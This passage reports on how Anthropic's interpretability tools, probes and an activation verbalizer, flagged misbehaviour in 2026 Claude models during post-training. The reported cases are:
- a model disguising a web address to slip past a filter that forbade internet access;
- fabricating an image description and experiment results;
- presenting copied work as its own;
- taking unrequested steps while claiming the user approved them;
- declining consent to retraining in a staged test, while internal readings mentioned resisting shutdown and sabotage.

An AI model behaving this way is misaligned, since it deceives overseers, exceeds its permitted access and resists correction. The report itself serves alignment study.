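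By mid-2026, Anthropic was relying less on individual SAE features. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, are the same model with different safeguards. During most of that model's post-training, Anthropic ran probes on every training transcript. It then gave a Claude-based investigator tools for examining the flagged transcripts, as it had for Claude Opus 4.8. The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which uses a newer activation verbalizer to describe the model's activations in words instead of listing features.

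In one case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access. The model said its next step was a harmless connection check, but it disguised a web address to get past a filter. The verbalizer's output described this as a deliberate trick. In another case, the model gave a detailed description of an image although it had received only a placeholder, and the verbalizer's output repeatedly called the answer fabricated. Labels could still be misleading with the new tools. For example, a probe for boredom flagged a session in which the model had copied from an existing solution and presented the result as ordinary engineering.

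The most dramatic verbalizer readings came from a staged ritual in which an AI tester led the model through "releasing" its safety dispositions. The tester then asked whether the model would consent to retraining that would prevent it from doing this again. The model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything or deceive its evaluators. On the same tokens, the verbalizer produced phrases such as "resist unjust shutdown" and "the adversary is the company/architects", and described the model as weighing sabotage.

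This is the closest these reports come to showing a model applying the idea of a rebellious AI to itself. But the model was rejecting sabotage at the time, and it would have needed to represent sabotage to do that. The tester had also built the whole conversation around the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, as Anthropic pointed out. Anthropic noted that the model showed no serious resistance here or in other behavioural tests, but still thought the readings suggested some gap between the model's internal and outward reactions.

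The same Anthropic report is not entirely consistent on this point. Its summary says the analyses indicate that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. The safer statement is in the detailed section, which cautions that the verbalizer can invent things and that its output alone shows only what the model associates with its situation, not what the model is reasoning about or acting on.

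Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It used the same kind of investigation for that model and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September. For the September model, Anthropic examined activity from an early version in transcripts it had already flagged as concerning. In some cases, the model did something it represented as against the rules but described it as routine. In others, it took an important step the user hadn't asked for while representing the user as having approved it.

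In one example, the model wrote two strategies for a computer game's opponent and claimed that one had won decisively in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. At the words making this claim, the verbalizer described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic said the findings were consistent with earlier models and did not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment. None of the patterns Anthropic lists is about takeover or revolt, and most concern tests, graders, missing caveats and made-up results.
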